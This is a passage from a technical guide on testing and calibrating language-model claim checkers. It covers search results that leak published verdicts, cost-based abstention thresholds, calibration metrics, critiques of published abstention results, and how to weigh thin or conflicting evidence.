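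A web search can also make a checker look better than it is by finding a page that already gives the verdict. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to each of 6,137 political claims. The models worked from memory alone, with web search, with six summaries of PolitiFact articles, or with both.

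| Model | Memory | Web search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating, which was the answer the models had to give, and the right summary was among the six for 98% of claims. The high scores therefore partly show that the models could copy a rating, and they don't show how well the models would judge the same evidence with the rating removed.

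The web search results have a similar problem. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim. In *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), annotators removed the verdict and the fact-checkers' analysis from PolitiFact articles. Models' average macro-F1 was about 11% lower on the edited articles than on the originals.

With web search enabled, Gemini included a web address in only 14 of its 6,137 answers. It may have searched very little, so its score in the "Web search" column may mostly reflect what it learned in training. Testers can't assume that a model used a tool just because the tool was enabled.

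The models also often gave a rating when the search found no relevant summary, although they were told to answer NEI in that case. This hardly affected their overall accuracy because the right summary was rarely missing.

### What to log and report

The `text_read` and `access_failure` fields show how much of a source the checker read and why it couldn't read more. A checker that searches needs a few more records for each claim:

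| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| `results` | Every query, with the addresses and exact snippets it returned, in order |
| `opened` | Each page the model requested and the text it received |
| `shown` | The passages in the prompt that produced the verdict |
| `first_verdict` | The model's verdict before any rule changed it |
| `cited` | The page and passage given as the reason for the verdict |

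Software should save these records as the checker runs, because search results and web pages change. Pavlíček and colleagues needed the model's first verdicts to discover that their rules had reduced the number of correct AVeriTeC verdicts from 71 to 65. One rule looked for reporting verbs, such as "said", and mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for one.

A published test should report the share of claims that the checker answered without opening a page, and the error rate with and without opening one. It should report these figures separately for each model and kind of claim, since pooling them can create a false difference. It also helps to rerun the snippet-only answers with the right page in the prompt. If most of the errors disappear, the pipeline should open pages automatically.

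Testers should repeat a run before concluding that a small difference between methods is real. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same search method twice on the full collection, the model received identical input for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. Testers should also report how often the search results included a published verdict on the claim, and give accuracy without those cases.

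In everyday use, the first answers to recheck are those where the checker returned "supports" based on snippets alone. The software can open the cited page and run the checker again on its text. If the page won't open, the software should show the user that the verdict is based only on a snippet.

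## Deciding when to abstain

A claim checker can still be uncertain after reading all the text it has. Suppose it has only the zelmorin abstract and assigns an 85% probability to "supports" being the right verdict on a claim. Whether it should give that verdict or abstain depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do and how much trouble an abstention would cause.

Let p be the probability that the checker's best definite verdict is right, L the cost of a wrong verdict and a the cost of abstaining. A right verdict costs nothing. Committing therefore costs (1 − p)L on average, and the checker should commit when

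(1 − p)L < a, which is the same as p > 1 − a/L.

If an abstention means the user spends 10 minutes with the paper and a wrong verdict wastes 50 minutes later, then a = 1 and L = 5 in units of ten minutes, and the threshold is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A checker that is 85% confident in "supports" should give that verdict, because committing loses 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 units on average, while abstaining loses 1.

The two kinds of wrong verdict can carry different penalties. If the penalty is 10 for a false "supports", 4 for a false "contradicts" and 1 for abstaining, the checker needs to be more than 90% confident to answer "supports" and more than 75% confident to answer "contradicts". It should therefore withhold a "supports" at 85% confidence, where the expected penalty is 1.5, but give a "contradicts" at 80%, where the expected penalty is 0.8.

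A fixed value for a is a simplification. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026) treats a fixed value as a special case of passing the decision to someone else, whose mistakes also count. Suppose reading the paper adds a loss of 0.5, and the reader misjudges 10% of claims, with a loss of 5 for each mistake. Then a = 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. If the reader misjudges 30% of claims on a technical subject, a rises to 2 and the threshold falls to 0.6. If the software can fetch more of the source instead, a is the expected loss from doing that.

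### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a checker reads an abstract and assigns a probability of 45% to "supports", 25% to "contradicts" and 30% to "not enough information" (NEI). "Supports" is the answer most likely to score a point, but it has a 55% chance of being wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 5, answering "supports" carries an average penalty of 2.75, compared with 1 for abstaining.

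*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that, in question answering, if a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it surveys score answers this way.

The remedy it proposes is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score from answering is then

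p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. This is the cost rule in different units. Abstaining forgoes the 1 point for a right answer, and a mistake forgoes that point and adds the penalty. A threshold of 0.8 needs a penalty of 4, which makes L = 5 and a = 1. For t = 0.75, the published text gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at anything above 67%.

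Claim-checking tests reward guessing somewhat less than tests that give no credit for abstaining, because a checker earns a point for answering "not enough information" (NEI) when the evidence doesn't settle the claim. This does little to discourage guessing when few claims are unsettled, as in Citation-Integrity, where 7% are labeled that way.

### Four measures on ten claims

The table below shows a hypothetical checker's best definite verdict on each of ten claims, ranked by confidence. The last column gives the error rate for all the claims from the top row down to that one.

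| Rank | Confidence | Checker's verdict | Correct verdict | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Supports | Supports | 0% |
| 2 | 0.96 | Supports | NEI | 50% |
| 3 | 0.94 | Contradicts | Contradicts | 33% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Supports | Supports | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | Supports | Supports | 20% |
| 6 | 0.85 | Contradicts | Contradicts | 17% |
| 7 | 0.82 | Supports | Supports | 14% |
| 8 | 0.69 | Supports | NEI | 25% |
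| 9 | 0.65 | Contradicts | NEI | 33% |
| 10 | 0.61 | Supports | Contradicts | 40% |

*Coverage* is the share of claims on which the checker commits to a verdict, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those claims. With a threshold of 0.8, the checker commits on seven of the ten claims and gets one wrong, so its coverage is 70% and its selective risk is 14%. If each error has a loss of L = 5 and each abstention a loss of a = 1, the total loss is 8, with 5 from the error and 3 from the abstentions. Committing on all ten claims would give a loss of 20, and abstaining on all ten would give a loss of 10.

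The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. The last column of the table gives its values from 10% coverage to 100%. The area under the curve (AURC) is roughly the average of that column, 0.26, and lower is better. With the same four errors, a checker would score 0.11 if it ranked them all last, and 0.40 on average if it ranked its verdicts at random.

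*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The tester sorts the verdicts into bands of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and weights the gaps by the number of verdicts:

| Confidence band | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
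| 0.8 to 0.9 | 3 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

ECE = 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.32.

The cost rule works only if the confidences are accurate and rank the verdicts usefully. AURC depends only on the ranking, so if the checker lowered every confidence by 0.2, the AURC would stay at 0.26, but no verdict would reach the 0.8 threshold. ECE depends on the confidence values, and giving every verdict a confidence of 60% would bring it to zero without ranking the verdicts.

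Ten claims are far too few for a real test. If the error at rank 2 had been at rank 7 instead, the AURC would have fallen from 0.26 to 0.11.

### Why confidence needs recalibrating for abstracts

Suppose a developer calibrates a checker on full papers, so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but on abstracts, verdicts given with that confidence are right only 60% of the time. The checker still gives these verdicts because 0.9 is above the 0.8 threshold. If the penalty is 5 for a wrong verdict and 1 for abstaining, each of these verdicts has an average penalty of 0.4 × 5 = 2, twice the penalty for abstaining.

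Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measured this kind of mismatch in question answering. They gave models the same question with different amounts of evidence and compared the models' confidence with their accuracy. Some questions needed three paragraphs, each building on the one before. Given only the first two, the models had an average confidence of 0.71 but answered correctly only 6% of the time. Confidence rose with every relevant paragraph, even when the decisive one was still missing.

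In one medical case, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B had to diagnose a two-day-old boy with a swollen abdomen. Given the history and an X-ray that suggested a blockage, it was 99% confident that it could answer, but only four of its ten answers were right. When it was also given the biopsy that settles the diagnosis, all ten were right, but its confidence could hardly rise because it was already so high.

Rescaling can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 in the stated confidence of four models. Fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy reduced the ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. A developer can do the same for a claim checker, with a separate curve for each evidence condition.

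A separate calibration curve for abstracts may still not be enough. Suppose the checker states 90% confidence for claims about both a trial's main result and its subgroups. With abstracts, it gets 95% of the main-result claims right but only 25% of the subgroup claims. One curve for all abstracts would give both kinds the same corrected number, because rescaling can't change how verdicts rank against each other. The developer needs a curve for each kind of claim, or a confidence score that depends on what is missing from the abstract.

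Li and colleagues trained such a score. They had the model answer each combination of question and evidence ten times and used the share of correct answers as the target. The score beat rescaling for all four models they tested. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B only on cases with complete evidence, it did worse on every measure.

This method needs a different training target when used for a claim checker. Li and colleagues count an answer as right even if it came from the model's memory, which makes sense for a diagnosis. A claim checker trained that way could learn to be confident about abstracts that don't settle the claim. Scoring the training answers against evidence-relative labels avoids this.

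### Checking a published claim about abstention

The published tables in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) don't support its conclusion that withholding low-confidence answers greatly reduces errors, often by half.

In their system, a language model splits each claim into conditions, and a smaller classifier compares each condition with the evidence. The system's confidence depends on how strongly the classifier finds that the evidence supports or contradicts an essential condition. They tried six language models for splitting claims and kept the same classifier. They tested the system on SciFact and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" from an abstract.

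The error rate at full coverage is 1 minus the accuracy and can be compared with the error rate at 80% coverage. The last column below is calculated from the other two. For FLAN-T5, an older Google model, the value is (0.440 − 0.8 × 0.463) / 0.2 = 0.35.

| Model, on PubMedQA | Error at full coverage | Error at 80% coverage | Implied error among withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 large | 0.440 | 0.463 | 0.35 |
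| GPT-4o-mini | 0.515 | 0.560 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | 0.560 | 0.590 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | 0.625 | 0.663 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.656 | 0.63 |

When the system withheld its least confident fifth of answers on PubMedQA, the error rate rose for all six models, because the withheld answers were right more often than the ones it kept. Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that abstaining can't raise the error rate if less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones, but that condition evidently didn't hold here.

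The differences are small, and the six results aren't independent because they share a classifier. The results are better evidence that abstaining didn't help than that it did harm.

The SciFact results have a different problem. In one variant, the researchers switched off the comparison with the evidence, so the system fell back on NEI for every claim. It scored an accuracy of 1.000 and a macro-F1 of 0.333. If NEI was right every time, every correct label was NEI. The macro-F1 fits, because it averages a perfect score for NEI with zeros for two verdicts that never occur:

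(1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.333.

In another variant, the system had to give a definite verdict on every claim, and its accuracy was 0.000. A set of labels containing only NEI would also produce this score.

The main results are also consistent with every label being NEI. In that case, each NEI answer is right, so precision is 1 and recall equals accuracy. GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 0.395, which gives an F1 for NEI of 2 × 0.395 / 1.395 = 0.566. Dividing by three gives 0.189, exactly the published macro-F1. The same calculation reproduces the other five models' scores to within about 0.001.

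This is an inference from the published tables, but the numbers are hard to explain any other way. Abdaljalil and colleagues warn that the perfect score doesn't mean perfect reasoning and attribute it to a default answer that matches the majority label. But a default answer can be 100% accurate only if every claim has the same label. SciFact contains both supported and contradicted claims, so something probably went wrong when the software loaded the labels. One possible cause is that the labels for SciFact's test portion aren't public, as Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues note.

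When every claim in a test set is labelled NEI (not enough information), accuracy is the share of claims on which the system answered NEI. Because no claim in the set is labelled supported or refuted, the test can't show whether a system that abstains still gives those verdicts when they are correct.

At least one of the error rates also can't be an exact measurement. On SciFact, FLAN-T5's error rate is 60.5% at full coverage and 49.6% at 80% coverage. Out of 100 claims, that is 60.5 errors in total and 39.7 among the 80 it kept, which would leave 20.8 errors among the 20 it withheld, which is impossible. The software probably estimated the 80% coverage figure by drawing a straight line between distant points on the curve.

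A PubMedQA result suggests the same thing. With the comparison switched off, the error rate was 0.825 at full coverage and exactly 0.8 times that, 0.660, at 80% coverage. The AURC was half the full-coverage error rate. A straight line starting at zero coverage and zero error would give these numbers. If the software added that starting point artificially, some of the published benefit of abstaining comes from it.

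### What too much caution costs

Abdaljalil and colleagues also set the cost of abstaining to zero. Under the cost rule, this makes the threshold 1, so a checker should commit only when it is certain. But each needless NEI gives the user another paper to read, which adds up over a long reference list.

Results from Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues on 2,035 claims show the harm this can do. Their rule changed the verdict to NEI whenever a language model and a smaller classifier disagreed. In the table, "corrected" is the number of wrong verdicts on open claims that became NEI, and "overridden" is the number of correct definite verdicts that became NEI. The last two columns are calculated from these counts, using L = 5 and a = 1.

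| Language model | Corrected | Overridden | Share of these verdicts that were right | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 133 | 92% | +89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 145 | 83% | +29 |
| Mistral 7B | 77 | 178 | 70% | −130 |

The rule lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points for all three models, but it also reduced Mistral 7B's total penalty. Each corrected error lowers the penalty by 4 and each correct verdict withheld raises it by 1, so Mistral's 77 corrections and 178 withheld correct verdicts reduced it by 130. The verdicts that the rule withheld from Mistral were right 70% of the time, below the 80% threshold. Those it withheld from Qwen3 were right 92% of the time, so the system should have kept them.

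The counts leave out wrong verdicts on settled claims that also became NEI. Including them would make the rule look better, perhaps enough to change the result for Llama 3.1.

The classifier recognised only 5% of the open claims and often gave definite verdicts based on tiny differences in its scores. All the open claims came from one dataset and all the contradicted ones from another, so the balance between corrections and losses could differ on other datasets.

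### Three tests of abstention from 2026

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, July 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.4 that could search the web and scholarly databases, run code and answer "uncertain". On 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false, it answered "uncertain" six times and got 87 of the other 89 right (97.8%). The same model with plain web search answered all 95 and got 93 right (97.9%).

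Both systems made two errors, so the agent's six abstentions didn't give it fewer errors than the plain search. With L = 5 and a = 1, the agent's total penalty was 16 and the plain search's was 10. The test left little room for improvement, since GPT-5.4 got 92 claims right without tools. Abstention might be more useful on a harder set.

The agent also had a higher ECE, 0.051 compared with 0.010. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted every "uncertain" as wrong. Yang acknowledges that plain search did better overall and presents the agent as a way to flag weak evidence.

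*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, May 2026) tested three models on the titles and abstracts of 200 cancer trials. The models had to say whether each trial accepted patients with localised cancer, metastatic cancer, both or neither, and they could answer "unclear". In a second condition, they also had to copy a supporting quote word for word from the abstract. The team ran each condition three times.

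| Model | Coverage, label only | Coverage, with quote | Macro-F1, label only | Macro-F1, with quote | Runs with an exact quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 84.3% | 0.910 | 0.916 | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 92.8% | 0.933 | 0.945 | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 94.5% | 0.828 | 0.777 | 91.2% |

The quote requirement lowered coverage for every model, and Claude's answers became less accurate. Software can easily check whether a quote is exact, but keeping only the answers with exact quotes barely changed the macro-F1. An exact quote may still fail to support the answer. When models judged whether each quote justified its label, they accepted only 48.0% to 78.8% of the quotes, depending on which model had answered and which was judging.

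Keeping only the answers a judge accepted raised Claude's macro-F1 from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917. For Gemini, this filtering did more harm than good. Only about 5 or 6 in 100 of its answers with exact quotes were wrong, but even the most lenient judge rejected 41% of its answers. Withholding 41 out of 100 answers would remove at most 6 errors and at least 35 correct answers. If an error counts four times as much as a withheld correct answer, that gains at most 24 points and loses at least 35.

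Some of the abstentions were probably correct, because the annotators used the full papers to settle the labels. In seven trials, one annotator changed "metastatic" to "both" after the full text showed that patients with localised disease were also eligible, so a model that judged those abstracts accurately would have been marked wrong.

**Medical answers with and without evidence.** Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (*Rethinking LLM Verification*, August 2026) had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judge each option in 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. The models answered "true" or "false" in one run and could also answer "unknown" in another. For half of the questions, they did both runs from memory and again with a written explanation based on a database of medical facts. The table gives the results for that half, calculated from the published accuracy and coverage.

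| Model and evidence | Wrong per 100, no abstaining | Wrong per 100, abstaining allowed | Abstentions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, memory | 11.1 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, explanation | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, memory | 15.7 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, explanation | 6.3 | 5.8 | 3.6 |

The models abstained more often with the explanation, but these figures suggest that they were worse at choosing which answers to withhold. Ranjan and colleagues conclude instead that abstention becomes more selective when the models have structured evidence. With the explanation, GPT-5.5 withheld 3.2 answers per 100 to avoid 0.5 errors, so most of the withheld answers would have been right. From memory, it withheld 2.1 to avoid 1.0. At L = 5, abstaining gave a slight net benefit from memory and a slight net loss with the explanation.

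These differences may not be reliable. On the other 1,000 questions, DeepSeek-R1 almost never abstained, yet its accuracy was 1.1 points higher in the run that allowed "unknown". So a change of prompt or ordinary variation between runs can move the scores by more than the half-point in question.

GPT-5.5's confidence was only moderately informative. When the model answered from memory, its expected calibration error was 0.085. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence 69% of the time (chance is 50%).

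The team also used "unknown" as a signal to look up definitions in SNOMED CT, a dictionary of medical terms, and have the model judge the question again. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the options rose from 92.0% to 96.2%, or about 168 more correct options. Only 64 of those had been "unknown", so most of the gain came from options the model had already judged. In the published prompt for the second round, the team told the model to compare all the options and that exactly one was true. That could explain many of the corrections, and a claim checker never has such a hint.

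### Setting a threshold in practice

Developers can test whether a checker abstains on the right claims by asking it for a best guess after every abstention. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *I-CALM*, using questions about obscure facts that the models had to answer from memory. When the prompt told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 29%. The best guesses showed that it had withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones.

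Zong and colleagues then tried a prompt that stated the payoffs (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining), asked for a confidence score and added principles about honesty. With this prompt, coverage was 56%, and the model kept 81% of its right answers. They consider this a better balance and describe the plain prompt as too cautious.

By the stated payoffs, however, GPT-5 mini did better with the plain prompt, scoring about 45 points per 100 questions, compared with 34 for the longer prompt. A model that never answered would have scored 40. The payoffs imply a threshold of 0.7, so a well-calibrated model that followed them would have been wrong on fewer than 30% of its answers. With the longer prompt, GPT-5 mini was wrong on 35.5%. Telling a model the payoffs therefore doesn't ensure that it applies them, and it's safer for the software to apply the threshold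 to recalibrated confidence.

Small changes in prompt wording also affect how often a model abstains, so a published coverage figure applies only to the prompt used to measure it. When Kim and colleagues tested reference checkers, one of Anthropic's Sonnet models answered "uncertain" for 2.0% of entries with one prompt and 8.7% with another.

For some tools, no abstention threshold makes the flags more reliable. Kim and colleagues' rule-based tool wrongly flagged 5.1% of valid references at full coverage and 5.6% when it left out the entries it couldn't verify. Its risk–coverage curve is flat, so reducing coverage further would leave the user more references to check without improving the flags.

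Estimating selective risk takes many claims. Abdaljalil and colleagues give a standard bound: with n committed verdicts, the chance that the measured risk is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). By this bound, a tester needs 738 committed verdicts, or about 1,230 claims at 60% coverage, to measure the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The bound is cautious. If the true risk is near 20%, about 250 committed verdicts are usually enough. The tester should choose the threshold on one set of claims and measure the risk on another, because a threshold picked for its good results will look better on the claims used to pick it than on new ones.

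Lowering the confidence threshold restores only the verdicts that the checker withheld for low confidence. It doesn't affect claims that the checker judged unresolved, or verdicts that a rule overrode, as in the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested. These three cases should therefore be recorded separately in the log.

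## Judging thin or conflicting evidence

A claim checker may lack a good basis for a verdict even after reading everything available. It may have found no relevant evidence, evidence on only part of the claim, a single weak study, or good studies that disagree. A checker with three verdicts usually returns "not enough information" (NEI) in all four cases, although the user needs to do something different in each.

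| Case | Claim | What the checker found | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant evidence | "Zelmorin improves sleep." | Trials of zelmorin that didn't measure sleep | NEI, with a list of what it searched |
| Evidence for part of the claim | "Zelmorin prevents migraine and is safe in older patients." | A good trial showing fewer migraine days, with no safety data for older patients | NEI for the whole claim, with a verdict on each part |
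| One weak study | "Zelmorin prevents migraine." | A trial of 24 patients who knew which treatment they were taking | NEI, with the study's result and its weaknesses |
| Good studies that disagree | "Zelmorin prevents migraine." | Two large trials, one with a clear benefit and one with none | "The evidence conflicts", with both results |

The last two cases arise when a claim is about the world. If the claim is only that a certain trial found fewer migraine days, the trial's report supports it, however weak the trial was. A checker therefore has to identify the kind of claim before it considers the quality of a study.

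Datasets draw these distinctions differently. The sleep claim would be NEI under FEVER's rules. The benchmark in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) labels claims without any support "refute", because it places the burden of proof on the claim. It reserves "uncertain" for claims that relevant evidence addresses but doesn't resolve. "Refute" there means that the evidence doesn't justify accepting the claim, but a user who sees only the label will probably think the claim is false.

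"Partially supported" is just as ambiguous. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), annotators could use it when the evidence was more specific than the claim, such as a trial in women for a claim about all adults. That differs from the second case in the table, where one of two assertions has no evidence. The same annotators called a claim unverifiable if they found nothing on PubMed in three minutes, then rated how likely a longer search was to succeed. A checker could usefully report that likelihood too.

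### Claims with several parts

When a claim joins several assertions with "and", the evidence supports the claim only if it supports every assertion, and contradicts the claim if it contradicts any of them. Otherwise the verdict is "not enough information" (NEI).

Some systems split a claim into parts before judging it. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare". A source may confirm the purchases without mentioning the reason for them, so the system lists the reason as a separate sub-claim. Pavlíček and colleagues instead require their model to report whether the evidence covers everything the claim asserts, and the software changes "supports" to NEI if it doesn't.

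Models often skip the less prominent part of a claim. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) wrote false claims in which the evidence supported the main point but contradicted a less prominent part. They compared these with ordinary false claims, in which the main point was wrong. The models could only accept or reject a claim, so a rejection could mean either "not enough information" (NEI) or "contradicts".

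| Evidence | Model | Supported claims accepted | Rejected when the main point was false | Rejected when a lesser part was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports | GPT-5.4 | 80% | 94% | 89% |
| Trial reports | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86% | 87% | 74% |
| Trial reports | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 92% | 86% |
| Charts | GPT-5.4 | 56% | 93% | 88% |
| Charts | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 76% | 87% | 61% |
| Charts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 95% | 83% |

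With about 200 claims of each kind, chance could produce a drop of five points, but not Gemini's drop of nearly 27 points on charts. GPT-5.4 and Claude did better at catching the false parts, but they also rejected more than 40% of the supported claims about charts, so some of their apparent care is a general tendency to reject claims.

Stricter instructions had the same effect on Gemini. When Liu and colleagues told it to list the parts of each claim and accept the claim only if the evidence supported all of them, it caught more false claims but also rejected more supported ones. This happens partly because errors accumulate across the parts of a claim. If a checker judges each part correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges all four parts of a four-part claim correctly only 81% of the time.

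Better retrieval probably wouldn't solve the problem. Giving the models the relevant facts one by one didn't consistently improve their results, but explaining how the facts fitted together helped. To check whether zelmorin worked better in women than in men, for instance, a model has to find two results and compare them.

In all these false claims, the evidence contradicted the lesser part. A part that the evidence doesn't mention, like zelmorin's safety in older patients, may be even easier to miss, because nothing in the text contradicts it.

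### Weighing two studies

When two studies disagree, a *likelihood ratio* expresses how strongly each one counts. It is the probability of the study's result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of that result if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. For two studies,

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂,

and the probability is odds / (1 + odds).

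Suppose the odds are even (1 to 1) before the checker reads anything. If two studies have likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3, they cancel out and the probability stays at 0.5. If the ratios are 9 and 1/2, the odds become 4.5 and the probability rises to 4.5 / 5.5, or about 0.82. The studies conflict in both cases, but with a commitment threshold of 0.8, the checker should answer "supports" in the second.

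The probability doesn't show how much evidence there is. Two strong studies with likelihood ratios of 30 and 1/30 leave it at 0.5, and so does reading nothing. A user who sees only "50% confident" can't tell a heavily studied dispute from a question nobody has examined.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the studies are independent: once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the other. Two papers about the same trial aren't independent. If each has a ratio of 3, multiplying them gives a probability of 0.9, but the trial should count only once, which gives 0.75. A checker can easily make this mistake when it retrieves both a preprint and its published version.

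The ratios also have to allow for study quality. Suppose a favourable result has a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so the ratio is 9. Now suppose there is an even chance that the study is so badly flawed that it would give a favourable result 90% of the time either way. The ratio falls to

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 1.8.

Combining this with the opposing ratio of 1/2 gives a probability of 0.47 instead of 0.82, so doubt about one study changes the label from "supports" to NEI.

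Starting from even odds is also an assumption. If 80% of similar claims are true, someone who wants to know whether a claim is true should start from odds of 4 to 1 in its favor. A checker that reports only what the evidence shows should start from even odds, because otherwise it would mix in knowledge from outside the text.

### Why an abstract rarely gives enough to set the ratios

An abstract may say only that a trial found "no significant difference" between zelmorin and placebo. How strongly this counts against the claim that zelmorin works depends on the trial's size. A trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit has a 20% chance of missing it. If there is no benefit, the chance of finding no significant benefit is about 97.5% under the usual test. The result is therefore 0.2 / 0.975, or about 0.21, times as likely if zelmorin works as if it doesn't. For a small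 trial with only a 20% chance of detecting the benefit, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.975, or about 0.82, which is barely evidence against the claim.

Weighing a favourable study with a ratio of 9 against the large trial gives a probability of 0.65, while weighing it against the small trial gives 0.88. These probabilities fall on opposite sides of the 0.8 threshold, even though the wording of the abstract is the same for both trials. A confidence interval would help to distinguish them, but judging whether the trial was flawed usually requires the methods section as well.

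A study's flaws may be hard to weigh even with the full paper. Polzak and colleagues describe a question about whether daily testing of pupils and staff exposed to COVID-19 led to more or fewer infections than ten days of isolation. The Cochrane review called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper and answered "no difference", relying on a rate ratio of 0.96. The confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.22, which is compatible with 25% fewer infections or 22% more. The ratio also covered only symptomatic infections, while the question was about all infections. None of the 24 models gave the reviewers' answer.

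### How models handle uncertain conclusions

That mistake was typical of models in MedEvidence, the 2025 benchmark that contains this question. They did best when the review had found a higher or lower outcome. Their recall was lowest when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". For a claim that a treatment works, the equivalent mistake is to answer "contradicts" when the evidence is inconclusive.

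DeepSeek V3, the most accurate model, was right 92.45% of the time when all of a review's sources agreed with its conclusion, but 41.21% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models, unlike human experts, aren't sceptical enough of weak studies.

However, they used DeepSeek V3 itself to measure the agreement. It answered each question from one source at a time, and a source counted as agreeing if that answer matched the review. For a question with a single source, "full agreement" therefore means that the model had already answered correctly from the same paper, so a later wrong answer would be surprising. The gap partly measures whether the model gives the same answer twice. A fairer test would have people judge what each source shows.

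Many Cochrane reviews rate how certain their evidence is, so this rating doesn't depend on the models' own judgments. The models were more accurate when the rating was higher. This fits the conclusion about scepticism, but it could also arise because reviews based on uncertain evidence more often end in "uncertain effect", an answer the models tend not to give.

The team tried to make the models more critical with an expert-guided prompt. The model first summarised each article separately, noting the population and grading the study on a scale from expert opinion up to combined analyses of randomised trials. It then answered from these summaries. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The prompt helped the five weakest models but hurt several of the best, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

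The prompt introduced both summarising and grading, so grading may not have caused the loss. A summary can leave out the one figure needed to answer the question. The scale also ranks studies mainly by design, so it barely distinguishes a good randomised trial from one missing a quarter of its data. Running the same two steps without the grading would show which change caused the loss.

Models can also be too uncertain. One question was whether drainage changes how often lymphocysts, pockets of fluid that can form after surgery, occur. One of the two studies had mixed results and the other found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 described the evidence as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had combined the numbers and found no difference. No model matched the review on this question either. Telling a model to be more sceptical would have made this error more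 likely.

### Answering when the evidence is insufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already observed the reluctance to abstain in question answering. Their paper, *Sufficient Context*, calls a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. Incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory texts all count as insufficient. When the text was insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

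The models abstained less when given any retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is desirable because the text often contained the answer.

The models were also right 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient, partly from memory and partly by luck. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against abstaining every time the text is insufficient, and instead combine a sufficiency rating with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain. That suits a question-answering system, but a claim checker must base its verdicts on the source.

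The low scores for two labels in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition suggest the same tendency to avoid them. The organisers' report, by Akhtar and colleagues, gives the best scores as 0.10 out of 1 for "not enough evidence" and 0.06 for "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Four of the seven systems scored zero on both.

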